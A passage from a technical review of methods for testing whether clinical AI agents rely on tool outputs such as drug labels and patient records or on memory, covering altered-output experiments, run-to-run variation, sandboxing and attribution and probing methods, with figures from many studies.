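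A drug whose label advice has changed makes a better test than a new drug. A model that knows nothing about a new drug may still guess correctly, but one that learned the old capecitabine label will tend to answer that genetic testing is optional, so a correct answer is stronger evidence that it read the new label. Invented patient records also keep the model from answering from memory, as long as nobody publishes them, but they test only whether the agent uses the record, not whether it follows the label.

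However, questions about new facts test the agent where it is least able to answer from memory. In the Kisunla example, Gao and colleagues describe TxAgent as recognizing a gap in its knowledge and calling a tool to fill it. An agent might do this reliably for new drugs and still answer from memory about warfarin or metformin, because it doesn't detect a gap there. Most prescriptions are for familiar drugs, so an agent that does well on new drugs still needs to be tested on familiar ones.

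### Right answers about an unidentified drug

A model can also answer a question correctly without knowing which drug it is about. Gao and colleagues tested this with DescriptionPC, a set of 626 DrugPC questions that replace the drug's name with a description of, for example, what it treats, how it works, and when patients shouldn't take it.

The model must first name the drug, and any drug that fits the description counts as correct. It then answers the multiple-choice question using the name it gave. A wrong name scores zero, even if the model picks the right option. The researchers also report how often the model picked the right option regardless of the name.

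The last two columns below are calculated from the published scores, on the assumption that both ways of scoring used the same answers.

| Model | Right answer | Right drug | Both right | Right answer when the drug was right | Right answer when the drug was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TxAgent | 90.4% | 60.1% | 56.5% | 94% | 85% |
| GPT-4o | 85.9% | 55.8% | 48.2% | 86% | 85% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 85.3% | 23.6% | 20.1% | 85% | 85% |

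Llama-3.1-70B answered 85.3% of the questions correctly, but only 20.1% when it also had to identify the drug. It did equally well whether or not it had the right drug, so knowing the drug apparently didn't help. GPT-4o did almost equally well either way. Only TxAgent did clearly better when it had identified the drug, perhaps because it could then look up the right label.

An agent can answer some questions without knowing the drug's name. For example, a question might describe a drug that blocks clotting factor Xa and prevents strokes in atrial fibrillation, then ask for its most serious common risk. The answer is bleeding, whether the drug is apixaban or rivaroxaban. In other questions, the description may contain the answer, or three of the four options may be implausible for any drug of that type.

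The stricter score can be unfair to a model that knows the drug's class, which is often all a clinician needs. Clinicians also normally name the drug. But if a model can get 85% without knowing the drug, a high ordinary score on such questions is little evidence that it consulted that drug's label. A benchmark for tool use needs questions whose answers differ between similar drugs, such as the exact dose limit in kidney disease.

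These scores are from 2025, and newer models can probably name more of the drugs from memory. That would raise the stricter score even if the models used their tools no better, so the test also needs a no-tool baseline.

### Setting up the comparison

**Paired questions.** The evaluator should use the same questions in both conditions and keep the result for each one. McNemar's test then uses only the questions whose result changed, and gives the probability that chance alone would produce a split at least this uneven. If 20 questions change from wrong to right and 5 from right to wrong, the probability is about 0.004. If the numbers are 8 and 2, the proportions are the same but the probability is about 0.11, which is too high to rule out chance.

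Answers to several questions about one patient are not independent, since one misread scan can make them all wrong. *EchoMERIT* (2026) tests agents that interpret heart ultrasounds on 140 questions about only 50 patients. It uses McNemar's test on the paired questions and resamples whole patients to calculate confidence intervals.

**Repeated runs.** The developers' model card, mims-harvard's *ATHENA R1 Qwen3 8B*, lists a temperature of 0.7 for the paper's experiments, so the same question can get different answers on different runs. Each of ATHENA-R1's main accuracy scores comes from a single run, and Gao and colleagues report the variation over five runs separately.

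In the example with 100 questions, the hospital should also run the agent twice without tools. If four answers change from right to wrong between those two runs, the five losses with tools may be mostly noise, but the 20 gains are too many to be noise. If the evaluator runs the agent five times with tools and five times without, they can compare how often it gets each question right. Going from one correct run to five is a much clearer gain than going from two to three.

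**Answer format.** Multiple-choice options help a model that has no tools, because it can recognize the right answer or rule out the others. When Gao and colleagues removed the options from DrugPC, TxAgent's score fell from 93.8% to 92.1% and Llama-3.1-70B's fell from 75.1% to 52.8%, so TxAgent's lead grew from 18.7 points to 39.3. Open-ended questions are also closer to clinical use, since a doctor rarely gives the agent four drugs to choose from.

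But a model then has to match each free-text answer to an option, and the score depends on which model does it. ATHENA-R1 scored 74.8% on TreatmentPC when it did the matching itself and 82.9% when GPT-5 did it. This 8.1-point difference is larger than any effect of tool access on GPT-5's own score. Gao and colleagues argue that ATHENA-R1 beats GPT-5's 72.2% whichever model does the matching, but when ATHENA-R1 does it, the lead is only about 12 of 456 cases, which could be chance.

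The model that matches answers to the options can also rely on its memory of medicine, picking the correct option when an answer is vague. An answer that recommends "metoprolol, bisoprolol or carvedilol" could get full credit if metoprolol is the only one of the three among the options, even though carvedilol is unsafe for a patient with asthma. The evaluator should use the same model to match answers in both conditions, without telling it which answers came from the agent with tools, and should let it reply that no single option fits.

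## Changing what the tools return

The most direct way to find out whether an answer depends on a tool output is to change the output and run the agent again. The agent keeps its prompt, its tools and its usual number of steps. Changing a specific fact in the output can also show whether the agent used that fact, whereas removing a tool takes away everything the tool returns.

### The steps

This altered-output test has five steps:

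1. Choose a fact that should decide the answer.
2. Write down how the answer should change.
3. Alter the fact everywhere the agent could find it.
4. Run the agent again with everything else the same.
5. Compare the new answer with the written prediction.

In the earlier apixaban example, the 82-year-old man met only one of the label's conditions for the lower dose. If the evaluator changes his creatinine result from 1.3 to 1.6 mg/dL, he meets two, and the answer should change from 5 to 2.5 mg twice daily.

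An agent that passes this test has used the patient's record, but it may still have applied the dosing rule from memory. To test whether it uses the label, the evaluator has to change the label and leave the patient's record unchanged. For example, if the changed label says one condition is enough for the lower dose, the answer should again change to 2.5 mg.

The evaluator should write the prediction first, or they may be tempted to count any change as a success afterwards. For example, an agent that raised the dose from 5 mg to 10 mg when the creatinine rose would have reacted to the record, but dangerously.

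Altering the fact everywhere is the hardest step. The old creatinine may also appear in a doctor's note or affect an estimate of kidney function, and an agent that finds either has a good reason to keep its answer. In *Don't Blindly Trust It*, Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) changed only what a search tool returned while Qwen2.5-7B answered general-knowledge questions. The model scored 44.8 out of 100 with correct search results and 4.7 when the results were always wrong. When an early result was wrong but later searches worked, it scored 39.1. Someone who altered only the early result would have seen a small effect and might have concluded that the model hardly used its search tool.

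The evaluator can alter the data behind the tools or use a proxy, a program that edits outputs before they reach the agent. Altering the data is usually better, because every tool that reads the data then returns the new value. *When Tools Silently Lie* (2026) uses a proxy and leaves the source data unchanged, because it tests whether agents check an output against the source. In a test of dependence, the unchanged source would let the agent discover the alteration.

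### Two controls

The first control is to rerun the agent with nothing altered. In *Same Patient, Different Order*, Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026) ran two small models five times on each of 50 tasks in a simulated hospital record system. At a temperature of 0.7, a common setting for randomness, Llama-3.1-8B placed orders in 43 of the tasks, and its orders differed between runs in all 43. In 28 of them, the difference was in a code, a recorded value or a dose. Two runs of the same task disagreed 78% of the time on average, compared with 29% for Qwen3-4B. If altering a tool output changed 80% of this Llama agent's orders, nearly all of that could be random variation.

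The altered-output test compares two runs, so the evaluator should subtract the rate at which two runs with unaltered outputs disagree. The share of tasks that varied at least once in five runs would be too high, because it grows with every extra run.

Setting the temperature to zero, so that the model always picks the most probable next word, doesn't remove the need for reruns. Bellibatlu and colleagues got identical outputs at temperature zero when their server handled one request at a time, but with other traffic, 4 of 12 test settings gave more than one output in 20 tries. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (*On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, 2026) collected 60,000 runs of coding agents and found that the same agent's score varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points from run to run, and that setting the temperature to zero didn't eliminate the variation.

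The second control is an irrelevant change, such as a different storage temperature in a drug label. It is needed because models sometimes change their answers after any edit. *Compared to What?* (Yang, Levy and colleagues, 2026) swapped the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions, and DeepSeek-R1 changed 14.9% of its answers. Rewording a sentence instead changed 14.1%. Reruns alone would not have revealed this problem. In a related test of two Llama models, 14 of 24 effects exceeded random variation, but 12 of those 14 were not significantly larger than the effect of rewording.

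The irrelevant change should be about as large as the relevant one. On one question in the same study, the share of changed answers rose from 6% to 14% as the researchers reworded more of the text. In *Can LLMs Value the Right Evidence?* (2026), adding repeated, irrelevant or paraphrased text also changed 8.3% to 31.7% of models' diagnoses.

It is also worth checking that the alteration reached the agent, most simply by asking the agent for the altered fact, such as the patient's latest creatinine. If the agent gives the old value, the evaluator has probably left a copy of it unchanged.

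### Forty altered doses

Suppose a hospital chooses 40 questions that its agent should answer with a dose from a drug label. It runs each question once as normal, once with a different dose in the label, and once more as normal. It then compares the second and third runs with the first.

| | Dose changed in the rerun | Dose unchanged in the rerun | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Dose changed with the altered label** | 3 | 23 | 26 |
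| **Dose unchanged with the altered label** | 1 | 13 | 14 |
| **Total** | 4 | 36 | 40 |

26/40 − 4/40 = 65% − 10% = 55 percentage points

The uncertainty depends on the 24 questions for which the altered run and the rerun gave different results:

standard error = √(23 + 1 − (23 − 1)²/40) / 40 ≈ 0.086

The estimated effect is about 55 points, with a 95% confidence interval of about 38 to 72. So the label clearly affects the agent's doses, but the hospital can't tell precisely by how much. It would need about 160 questions to halve the interval's width.

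The dose given in a changed answer can also show whether the agent used the label. Suppose 22 of the 26 changed answers gave the dose in the altered label, and four gave some other dose, about as many as changed at random in the reruns. If no unaltered run gave the altered dose, those 22 answers almost certainly depended on the label. Changing the label to an unusual but plausible dose can therefore show that the answer to a single question depended on it.

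The hospital should read the logs for the 14 unchanged answers. They might show that the agent never opened the label in three cases, reported that the dose looked wrong in four, and gave the old dose without comment in seven. Those seven would be the clearest sign that it answered from memory.

The three cases without a call can distort the result. Roy, Rashid and Mia (2026), in *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings*, had a tool return false findings about medical images. Claude Sonnet 5 gave up a correct answer in 3 of 15 cases (20.0%), but it had called the tool in only eight, so the rate was 37.5% among cases where it received the false finding. Zhan, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *MedToolFault and MedGuard*, keep cases without a call in the total and separately record how often the agent received the altered output. A hospital could do the same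 and report both 26 of all 40 cases and 26 of the 37 with a call.

If the hospital also made an irrelevant change in 40 more runs and six doses changed, the effect of the altered dose would be (26 − 6)/40, or 50 percentage points. The hospital should not also subtract the four changes in the reruns, because the runs with an irrelevant change already include random variation.

### The Causal Sensitivity Score

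Matt Turk of Protege Data Lab, part of a data company, developed a clinical version of this test in *Counterfactual Evaluation Reveals Hidden Capability Profiles in Clinical LLMs and Agents*. It uses 224 cases from tumour boards, meetings where specialists agree on a cancer patient's treatment. Each case has a patient record, typically about 80,000 characters long, and a list of treatments that expert oncologists agreed on.

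Turk wrote 12 alterations in five families. He fixed the expected change and the scoring rule for each before testing any model.

| Family | What changes in the record | Altered cases scored | Range of model scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biomarker flip | A tumour marker changes, for example from positive to negative | 129 | 0.326–0.523 |
| Prior treatment | An earlier treatment has failed | 269 | 0.582–0.868 |
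| Biomarker removal | Mentions of a marker disappear | 80 | 0.225–0.406 |
| Surgery status | An operation appears or disappears | 306 | 0.039–0.172 |
| Stage | The cancer is at a different stage | 5 | 0.300–1.000 |

One alteration replaces "HER2-positive" with "HER2-negative" in cases of breast or stomach cancer. Drugs such as trastuzumab target the HER2 protein, so the model should stop recommending them after the change. The model scores 1 if it drops all of these drugs, 0.5 if it drops some or only hedges in its explanation, and 0 if it changes nothing. The Causal Sensitivity Score is the average of these scores over all the altered cases.

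In the main experiment, six models received the records directly, without tools. Turk compared their sensitivity scores with a coverage score, which mostly measures how many of the agreed treatments a model recommends for the original case.

| Model | Causal Sensitivity Score (rank) | Coverage score (rank) |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.20 | 0.473 (1) | 0.480 (6) |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.439 (2) | 0.548 (5) |
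| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.432 (3) | 0.595 (2) |
| GPT-5 | 0.427 (4) | 0.610 (1) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.394 (5) | 0.575 (3) |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.309 (6) | 0.575 (4) |

The statistics only weakly support Turk's description of the two rankings as nearly opposite. The rank correlation is −0.49, where −1 would be a complete reversal. With only six models, chance alone would produce a correlation at least this strong 36% of the time (p = 0.36).

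The surgery family makes up 39% of the scored cases, so it also has a large influence on the ranking. Without it, the correlation is about zero, so the claim that the rankings are nearly opposite depends on the surgery cases. Grok 4.20 still comes first and GPT-5.4 last, so the finding that a model can do fairly well on coverage and badly on sensitivity still holds.

The choice of judge doesn't seem to explain GPT-5.4's last place either. GPT-5.4 judged the other five models, and Claude Opus 4.7 judged GPT-5.4. When Opus judged all six, the other five models' scores fell by 4 to 7 points, but the ranking stayed the same.

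Turk ran each original and each altered case only once per model, so the scores don't account for random variation between runs. The scoring rule reduces this problem somewhat, because a model is unlikely to drop every HER2 drug by chance.

### The same test on agents

Turk then gave the models a tool and repeated 100 of the surgery alterations. The agents started without the record and could use the tool to read its ten sections one at a time. The alteration was in the record, so it reached the agents through the tool.

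| Model | Score without tools | Score with the tool | Fully correct updates with the tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.070 | 0.273 | 14% |
| GPT-5 | 0.065 | 0.235 | 8% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.115 | 0.235 | 8% |
| Grok 4.20 | 0.170 | 0.230 | 5% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.135 | 0.160 | 3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.050 | 0.050 | 0% |

Five of the six models improved, although GPT-5.4-mini's gain could easily be chance, since it did better on 19 cases and worse on 13. The models averaged 7.0 to 8.3 tool calls per case and opened the section on procedures about equally often. GPT-5.4 therefore read much the same sections as the others, but its score stayed at 0.050, so checking only its tool calls would not have revealed the problem.

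Even the best score, 0.273, overstates how often the model changed its recommendations, because Turk's rule for a deleted operation gives half a point to a model that acknowledges the change but keeps its recommendations. The patient would receive the same treatment as if the model had scored zero. Claude Sonnet 4.6 fully updated its recommendations in only 14% of cases.

Turk suggests that GPT-5.4 can find information but has trouble responding to it, though Turk doesn't regard this as proven. The tool cut off each section at 8 KB, so agents may have missed part of a long record. That limit applied to every model, so the difference between models is better evidence than the low scores.

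### Flaws in the altered records

Three medical professionals scored a sample of 100 altered cases from the experiment without tools. They flagged 37 as medically incoherent, including 29 of the 49 surgery cases. Some alterations had added curative surgery to the record of a patient whose cancer had already spread. Turk reports that surgery scores stay low without the flagged cases, but that leaves only 20 surgery cases across six models.

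The alterations may also have been incomplete in some records. The software that made them searched for fixed text patterns, so it could delete an operation from the list of procedures but leave "post-op" in a later note. A model that still recommended chemotherapy after surgery would then have scored zero even though its reading of the record was sensible. Similarly, the search pattern for the HER2 alteration would miss a note that says "HER2 amplified". Turk hasn't measured how often this happened. An agent that opened most of the ten sections would have had a good chance of finding anything the software missed.

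The judge is another weak point. Its agreement with the majority of the three professionals, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.67 for biomarker flips but only 0.16 for surgery. The average surgery scores were close, at 0.10 from the judge and 0.09 from the professionals, but two raters can reach similar averages while giving credit to different cases when most scores are zero.

Turk, the study's only author, wrote the scoring rules himself, without independent clinical review. He plans to stop adding such operations to the records of patients with metastatic cancer, and to give half a point to a model that explicitly rejects an incoherent record.

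The surgery scores are therefore a poor estimate of how often models ignore a real change. The biomarker flips are more convincing because the judge agreed more closely with people on them. The best model still scored only 0.523 on those flips. Hou and colleagues found a similar weakness with cleaner pairs of medication questions.

### When the agent is right not to change its answer

A low score can also mean that the agent noticed something wrong. If a label gives ten times the usual dose, a careful agent should question it.

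*ClashEval* (Wu, Wu and Zou, 2024) tested this with 249 questions about drug doses. The study multiplied the dose in a reference text by factors from 0.1 to 10 and recorded whether models adopted the changed dose. For example, without the text, GPT-4o gave 20 mg a day as the maximum dose of olanzapine, an antipsychotic, when the correct answer was 30 mg. It accepted 30 mg and 45 mg from the text, but went back to 20 mg when the text gave 300 mg. In general, models adopted a dose less often the further it was from their own answer. An evaluator who used only the 300 mg version would have concluded that GPT-4o ignored the text.

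When a tool's output doesn't change an agent's answer, it is often hard to tell whether the agent had good reason to doubt the output or simply ignored it. In Roy and colleagues' study, Claude Opus 5 gave the same answer in 16 of 18 cases whether the tool returned the correct finding or its opposite. Perhaps it relied on its own reading of the image. But it had answered five of the 18 cases wrongly without the tool, and the published counts imply that at least three of those answers stayed wrong when the tool was right, so disregarding the tool wasn't always justified.

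The final answers help to separate agents that keep their dose and report a suspicious label from agents that keep their dose silently, as in the 40-question example. The reverse problem, accepting false outputs, is also common. *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* (Yang, Song and colleagues, 2026) found that agents sometimes question an output in their reasoning.

The evaluator can avoid much of this ambiguity by making the altered case believable. A creatinine of 1.6 is unremarkable in an 82-year-old, so if the rest of the record is consistent with it, the agent has no good reason to doubt it.

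### Choosing alterations for each tool

| Tool | Suitable alteration | What else has to match |
|---|---|---|
| Drug label | Change a dose limit to another available strength, such as 100/20 to 50/20 mg of Cobenfy for older patients | Other sections of the label and any dosing summary |
| Interaction checker | Change "no known interaction" to "avoid together" for a less familiar pair of drugs | The interaction sections of both labels |
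| Laboratory values | Move a result across a treatment threshold, such as creatinine from 1.3 to 1.6 mg/dL | Doctors' notes, warning flags and anything calculated from the result |
| Calculator | Change an input so that the result changes too | Every place that lists the input |

Well-known drug interactions are a poor choice for this test, because an agent that keeps warning about aspirin and warfarin after the checker reports no interaction may be right to distrust the checker.

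*DeVisE* (2025) offers a useful pattern for changing laboratory values. It changes one vital sign at a time in hospital admission notes and draws the new values from five levels of severity. The researchers used a language model to find the original values in the notes, but it got about 5% of them wrong, so they checked every note by hand.

A test that changes a calculator's result has to change the input to match. In one question from *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), for example, changing a patient's weight from 50 to 100 kg raises the loading dose of heparin, an anticoagulant, from 1,500 to 3,000 units. If only the result changed, the agent could notice that the calculation was wrong, although some agents wouldn't. In *Don't Blindly Trust It*, Qwen2.5-7B solved 83% of school maths problems with a working calculator, 52% when the calculator returned nothing useful and 14% when it returned wrong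 results.

Changing the input has a drawback too, because the agent may calculate the score itself and ignore the calculator. To test whether the agent uses the calculator, a hospital could invent a risk score with a formula that no model has seen.

A clinician should review every alteration. When a model in *Beyond Accuracy* had to edit a case so that a different answer became correct, it changed the 24-year-old patient from a man to a woman. An automated judge rated the edit 5 out of 5 for plausibility, but the researchers classed it as invalid.

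### Why the test belongs in a sandbox

In live care, an agent that passed this test would recommend the wrong dose for a real patient. Even if the evaluator corrected the record a minute later, a doctor might already have acted on the advice or copied it into a note. The test should therefore run in a sandbox, a separate copy of the system with invented or de-identified patients and no connection to real orders.

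If an agent can place orders, interfering with its tools carries the added risk of unexpected effects. Zhan and colleagues used a virtual record system, with no patients at risk, to simulate orders that went through even though the agent received only a timeout message. With an ordinary retry policy, Qwen3-8B created duplicate orders in 51 of 60 such cases.

The sandbox should respond as the real system would. Bellibatlu and colleagues used a sandbox that reports success for any order it can parse but never carries the order out. When they sent the same order to the real record server at two addresses their agents had used, the server accepted one and rejected the other. An agent in that sandbox gets no error when its order would have failed on the real server, so it cannot correct the order.

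The sandbox also needs the same model version, prompt and harness as the live agent, since a change in any of them could alter how the agent uses its tools. The evaluator should restore the original data after each run, or an order the agent placed in one run could affect the next.

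## Measuring the influence of tool outputs and memory inside the model

The altered-output test needs a believable edit and a fresh run for every case. Some researchers instead take an answer the model has already written and look for its source in the model's probabilities or internal activity. With access to the model's weights, a hospital could use these methods on logged answers without altering any records. Most of the evidence for them comes from small open models, and little of it comes from medicine.

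### Removing inputs and recalculating the probability

Context attribution means finding the parts of the input that led a model to write a particular statement. If a drug label led the model to a dose, the model should find that dose less probable without the label. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024), the origin of much of this work, turns the idea into a procedure:

1. Divide the input into sources, such as sentences or tool outputs.
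2. Remove a random selection of them.
3. Have the model calculate the probability of the statement it originally wrote, given what is left. It doesn't write a new answer.
4. Repeat with other random selections.
5. Fit a weight for each source.

The weights come from this equation:

ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) ≈ *b* + *w*₁*v*₁ + *w*₂*v*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*v*ₙ

Here *p* is the probability of the statement, each *v* is 1 if a source is present and 0 if it is missing, and each *w* is that source's attribution score. The baseline *b* estimates the log odds of the statement with every source removed. The fitting method, LASSO, sets small weights to zero, which works because a statement usually depends on only a few sources. In one example, 32 random selections were enough for an input of 98 sentences.

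*How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (Trinh, Zhu and Szyller, 2026) tested how well ContextCite's scores predict the effect of removing text. With Llama-3-8B, the rank correlation between predicted and actual effects was 0.97 on TyDi QA and 0.87 on HotpotQA, both question-answering sets, and 0.94 on news summaries.

Later methods need less computation. The method in *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) learns how to weight the model's attention, the mechanism by which the model draws on earlier text, and performs about as well as a ContextCite-style fit that uses many removals. *Attributing Response to Context* (2025) reports that its method finds the correct source sentence better than earlier methods on three general question-answering sets, with an average gain of about 10.7%.

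### Three tool outputs, worked through

Suppose an agent has looked up Cobenfy's dosage, its use in older patients and its side effects, and answers that a 70-year-old can take at most 100/20 mg twice daily. The invented probabilities below are for that statement. The older model has no information about the drug, while the newer one has memorized its label.

| Dosage | Geriatric use | Side effects | Older model | Newer model |
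|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present | Present | Present | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| Present | Present | Removed | 0.96 | 0.98 |
| Present | Removed | Present | 0.90 | 0.97 |
| Present | Removed | Removed | 0.91 | 0.97 |
| Removed | Present | Present | 0.20 | 0.96 |
| Removed | Present | Removed | 0.19 | 0.96 |
| Removed | Removed | Present | 0.10 | 0.95 |
| Removed | Removed | Removed | 0.10 | 0.95 |

With only three sources, we can try all eight combinations and use ordinary least squares instead of LASSO. Each weight is then the average log odds with the source minus the average without it. For the dosage output and the older model:

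(2.94 + 3.18 + 2.20 + 2.31)/4 − (−1.39 − 1.45 − 2.20 − 2.20)/4 ≈ 4.5

The geriatric output gets a weight of 0.8 and the side-effects output gets −0.1, which LASSO would probably set to zero. The dosage output's weight of 4.5 means that it multiplied the odds of this dose by about 90, so the older model clearly relied on it.

For the newer model, the weights are 0.6, 0.3 and 0. The dosage output didn't double the odds, because the model would have given the same dose without it. But ContextCite only removes text, so these low weights don't show whether the newer model would follow a changed label.

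### When the model already knows the answer

Trinh and colleagues tested this problem by training three open models on a set of cybersecurity texts. They then paired each question with three passages from those texts and three from texts not used in that training. They adapted four attribution methods, including ContextCite, to label each passage's content as already in the model's weights or new to the model. The best result was 52% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing.

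That test was arguably too hard. It used only questions that the trained model could answer without any passages, so the model may not have needed either kind of passage. The labels also recorded whether a passage had been in the training texts, not whether the model used it.

A comparison of the same models before and after training is more convincing. The methods ranked the passages differently once the models had learned some of the content, with an overlap of only 0.34 to 0.56 on a scale where 1 means identical rankings. A low attribution score can therefore mean either that a passage is irrelevant or that the model already knows its content, and a reviewer couldn't tell which for a familiar drug.

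### Agents with many tool calls

Agents add another difficulty because they repeat what they have read. If TxAgent writes "the label gives 100/20 mg for older patients" in a thought, removing the label from the log still leaves the dose in that thought. An attribution method would then attribute the answer to the thought rather than the label.

*Tokengeist* (Tang, Barke and Agarwal, 2026) gives an example in which an airline customer service agent told a customer that travel insurance would cover a full refund. Ordinary attribution traced this claim to the result of the cancellation tool, which didn't mention insurance. But the claim came from an earlier message in which the agent had combined the customer's health reason with an insurance field in a booking record.

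Tokengeist traces such chains backwards. It scores all earlier turns, keeps up to three, and repeats the process for each of those that the agent wrote. When it reaches a tool result, it goes to the call that requested it and traces where the call's arguments came from. It stops at messages from the user or the system.

The researchers tested it on 685 conversations with tool-using agents. Across four open models with at most 8 billion parameters, it found 82 to 94% of the original sources (user and system messages), compared with 11 to 38% for ordinary attribution. Because those sources exclude tool outputs, a better measure for tool outputs is the F1 score for finding every relevant turn, which accounts for both missed turns and false alarms. On the airline and retail conversations, this score rose from 24 to 68 out of 100 when Llama-3.1-8B did the attribution using its average attention.

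GPT-4.1 wrote the agent's side of those conversations, so the method can work on logs from a closed model. But running an open model on those logs can only show where the information appears, not what GPT-4.1 used. For a closed model, the method is therefore closer to checking whether the log supports the agent's output than whether the output depended on it. Language models also wrote the reference answers, and Tang and colleagues acknowledge that their scores measure agreement with those annotations, not with the model's internal causes.

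Tracing long logs also takes a lot of compute. ContextCite needs at least 32 passes through the model in its standard setup. If Tokengeist follows three turns at each of eight levels, its theoretical worst case is thousands of passes, although it reduces this by not tracing the same turn twice. *Long-Horizon Agent Trajectory Attribution* (2026) finds that the causes of an agent's behaviour often lie far back in the log, so tracing only nearby steps to save compute would miss many of them.

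Even a correct attribution doesn't show that the agent used the source well. In a case from *The Why Behind the Action* (2026), an agent had to find a country of origin and wrongly answered Belarus. An early tool output had the highest influence score, but the agent had never established a clear chain of evidence from it. Similarly, if a clinical agent applied the label's general dose limit to an older patient, the label would have a high influence score but the dose would be wrong.

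The closest clinical test involves summaries rather than agents. *From Attribution to Abstention* (2026) uses attention to trace each summary back to its source text. With Qwen3-8B, it reached an F1 of 92.2 on radiology reports and 88.5 on clinical dialogues. With HuatuoGPT-Vision-7B, a medical model, it reached 97.2 and 94.1. But a model is unlikely to have memorized a particular patient's findings, so this doesn't test whether attention can show if a claim came from a drug label or from the model's memory.

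### Comparing attention with stored facts

Other methods identify which parts of the network contributed to each word. Attention heads carry information forward from earlier text, and feed-forward layers seem to hold much of what the model learned in training. *ReDeEP* (Sun, Zang and colleagues, 2024) presents a detector that compares the contributions of the two.

Its external context score takes the tenth of the supplied text that an attention head focuses on most, and measures how similar the model's internal representation of that text is to that of the word it is writing. Its parametric knowledge score measures how much a feed-forward layer changes the model's prediction of the next word. The detector combines them:

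hallucination score = α × (parametric knowledge scores) − β × (external context scores)

Each bracket is a sum over selected layers or heads, and α and β are fitted to examples. In Llama-2-7B, 1,006 of the 1,024 attention heads had higher context scores on truthful responses than on hallucinated ones.

The table gives the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that the detector ranks a random hallucinated response above a random truthful one. Guessing gives 0.5. The figures are for the version that scores chunks of text.

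| Model | RAGTruth | Dolly (AC) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0.746 | 0.795 |
| Llama-2-13B | 0.824 | 0.842 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.729 | 0.735 |

On RAGTruth, the best competing method for Llama-2-7B scored 0.729, so the gain was small.

Yeh, Li and Mallick (2025) object in *LUMINA* that ReDeEP needs separate tuning for each model and dataset, and that nobody had checked whether its scores reflect the use of text or memory. Their detector measures the use of text by replacing the supplied documents with random ones and comparing how much the predicted words change. It measures the use of memory by how late in the network the next-word prediction settles. The detector scored above 0.9 on HalluRAG with four open models.

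They also checked the scores against situations with a known difference. For example, the context score should be higher with documents than without them, and it was. But these tests compared averages over more than 65,000 tokens, so they give little evidence about whether the score for a single answer is right.

*FACTUM* (2026) adds that ReDeEP's context score covers the whole prompt, including the instructions and the question. *InterpDetect* (2025) finds that signals from a model with 0.6 billion parameters can detect hallucinations by larger models. This suggests that the signals partly reflect how difficult the text is, since signals from a small model can't show what a larger one had in memory.

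A more basic problem for clinical use is that these datasets label an answer as truthful if the documents support it, even when the model recalled it from memory. A detector could therefore have a perfect AUC and never flag a dose recalled from memory that matches the tool's output.

### Probes trained on internal activity

A probe is a small classifier that takes a model's internal activations as input. To train one to recognize when an answer comes from memory, researchers need answers whose source they already know. Brink, Boer and Ulmer (2026) produced such answers from Wikipedia passages in *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models*. If a model could name a person or place without help, they deleted the name from the passage, so the model had to recall it. Otherwise they left the name in, and the model had to get it from the passage.

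On held-out examples, the probes reached F1 scores of up to 0.96 with Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B. A classifier given only the wording of the passages reached about 0.65 to 0.67, so wording alone doesn't explain the result. A simpler probe was 92 to 99% accurate on two other question sets, SQuAD and WebQuestions.

The probe was less reliable when the researchers put the correct answer into an unrelated passage, a case in which the model should have answered from memory. The simple probe's score fell to 0.724 and a more complex one's to 0.541. The probes evidently respond partly to whether the answer is visible.

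This matters for questions that the model could answer from either memory or the passage. The probe attributed 87.1% of those answers to the passage, which Brink and colleagues interpret as a preference for supplied text. They may be right, but nobody knows the true source of those answers, and the passage always contained an answer that the probe may have detected whether or not the model used it. The same problem arises when an agent has just looked up a familiar drug.

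Each model also needs its own probe, and a retrained model may need a new one. Using the right source doesn't guarantee a correct answer either, as many errors remained when the model had done so.

### A toaster as a medical treatment

In *Faithfulness vs. Safety*, Mo, Venkatayogi and colleagues (2026) replaced treatments in clinical trial reports with absurd or dangerous ones, which models mostly accepted. To follow the memory of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct as it read, they trained a probe to separate real treatments from non-medical objects, with each term presented on its own. They then applied the probe to each occurrence of "toaster" in an altered report.

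At first the model represented the toaster as an object, but after about six mentions it consistently represented the toaster as a treatment. This change didn't fully happen when the researchers scattered the word through random sentences from trials, so medical context alone was not enough to cause the full change. Mo and colleagues conclude that the model's knowledge of toasters was briefly active and then overridden.

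"Overridden" may be too strong. The model may have been tracking the word's role in the report while retaining its ordinary meaning, as a person would if "toaster" were the code name of a drug. The analysis covers only one word in one model, but it shows that a single measurement can mislead, because a probe applied at the first mention would have given a different result from one applied at the seventh.

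### Asking the model where its answer came from

The easiest method is to ask the model what influenced its answer, or to read the reasoning it wrote before answering. In the clinical summary study, models that had to cite their own sources did only slightly better than random, with F1 scores mostly in the low 30s.

Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues (2026), in *Context or Knowledge*, studied how a model produces such a report. Four open models answered simple factual questions after reading a one-sentence document, and were then asked whether the answer came from "context" or "knowledge". Between the two questions, the researchers edited the model's cache, its stored internal results for the text so far.

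Removing or replacing the document in the cache never changed the report. But copying in the cached question and answer from a run with a different kind of document made the report match that other run every time, even though the words of the question and answer were identical. The models therefore based their reports on a trace left over from answering rather than on rereading the document.

That is mildly encouraging, because the report has some connection to how the model produced the answer. Shifting the same trace while the model was answering also changed which source it used, though less reliably. But the trace may record only that a suitable document was available. For example, a model that has just read that Paris is the capital of France reports "context" when asked for the capital, although it could have answered without it. Afendulev and colleagues could not distinguish between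 a document being available and the model using it, and they don't claim that such reports are generally accurate.

An agent's written reasoning has the same weakness. An agent that writes "According to the label, the maximum is 100/20 mg" may be reporting the label correctly even if it arrived at the dose some other way.

### Testing these methods on a clinical agent

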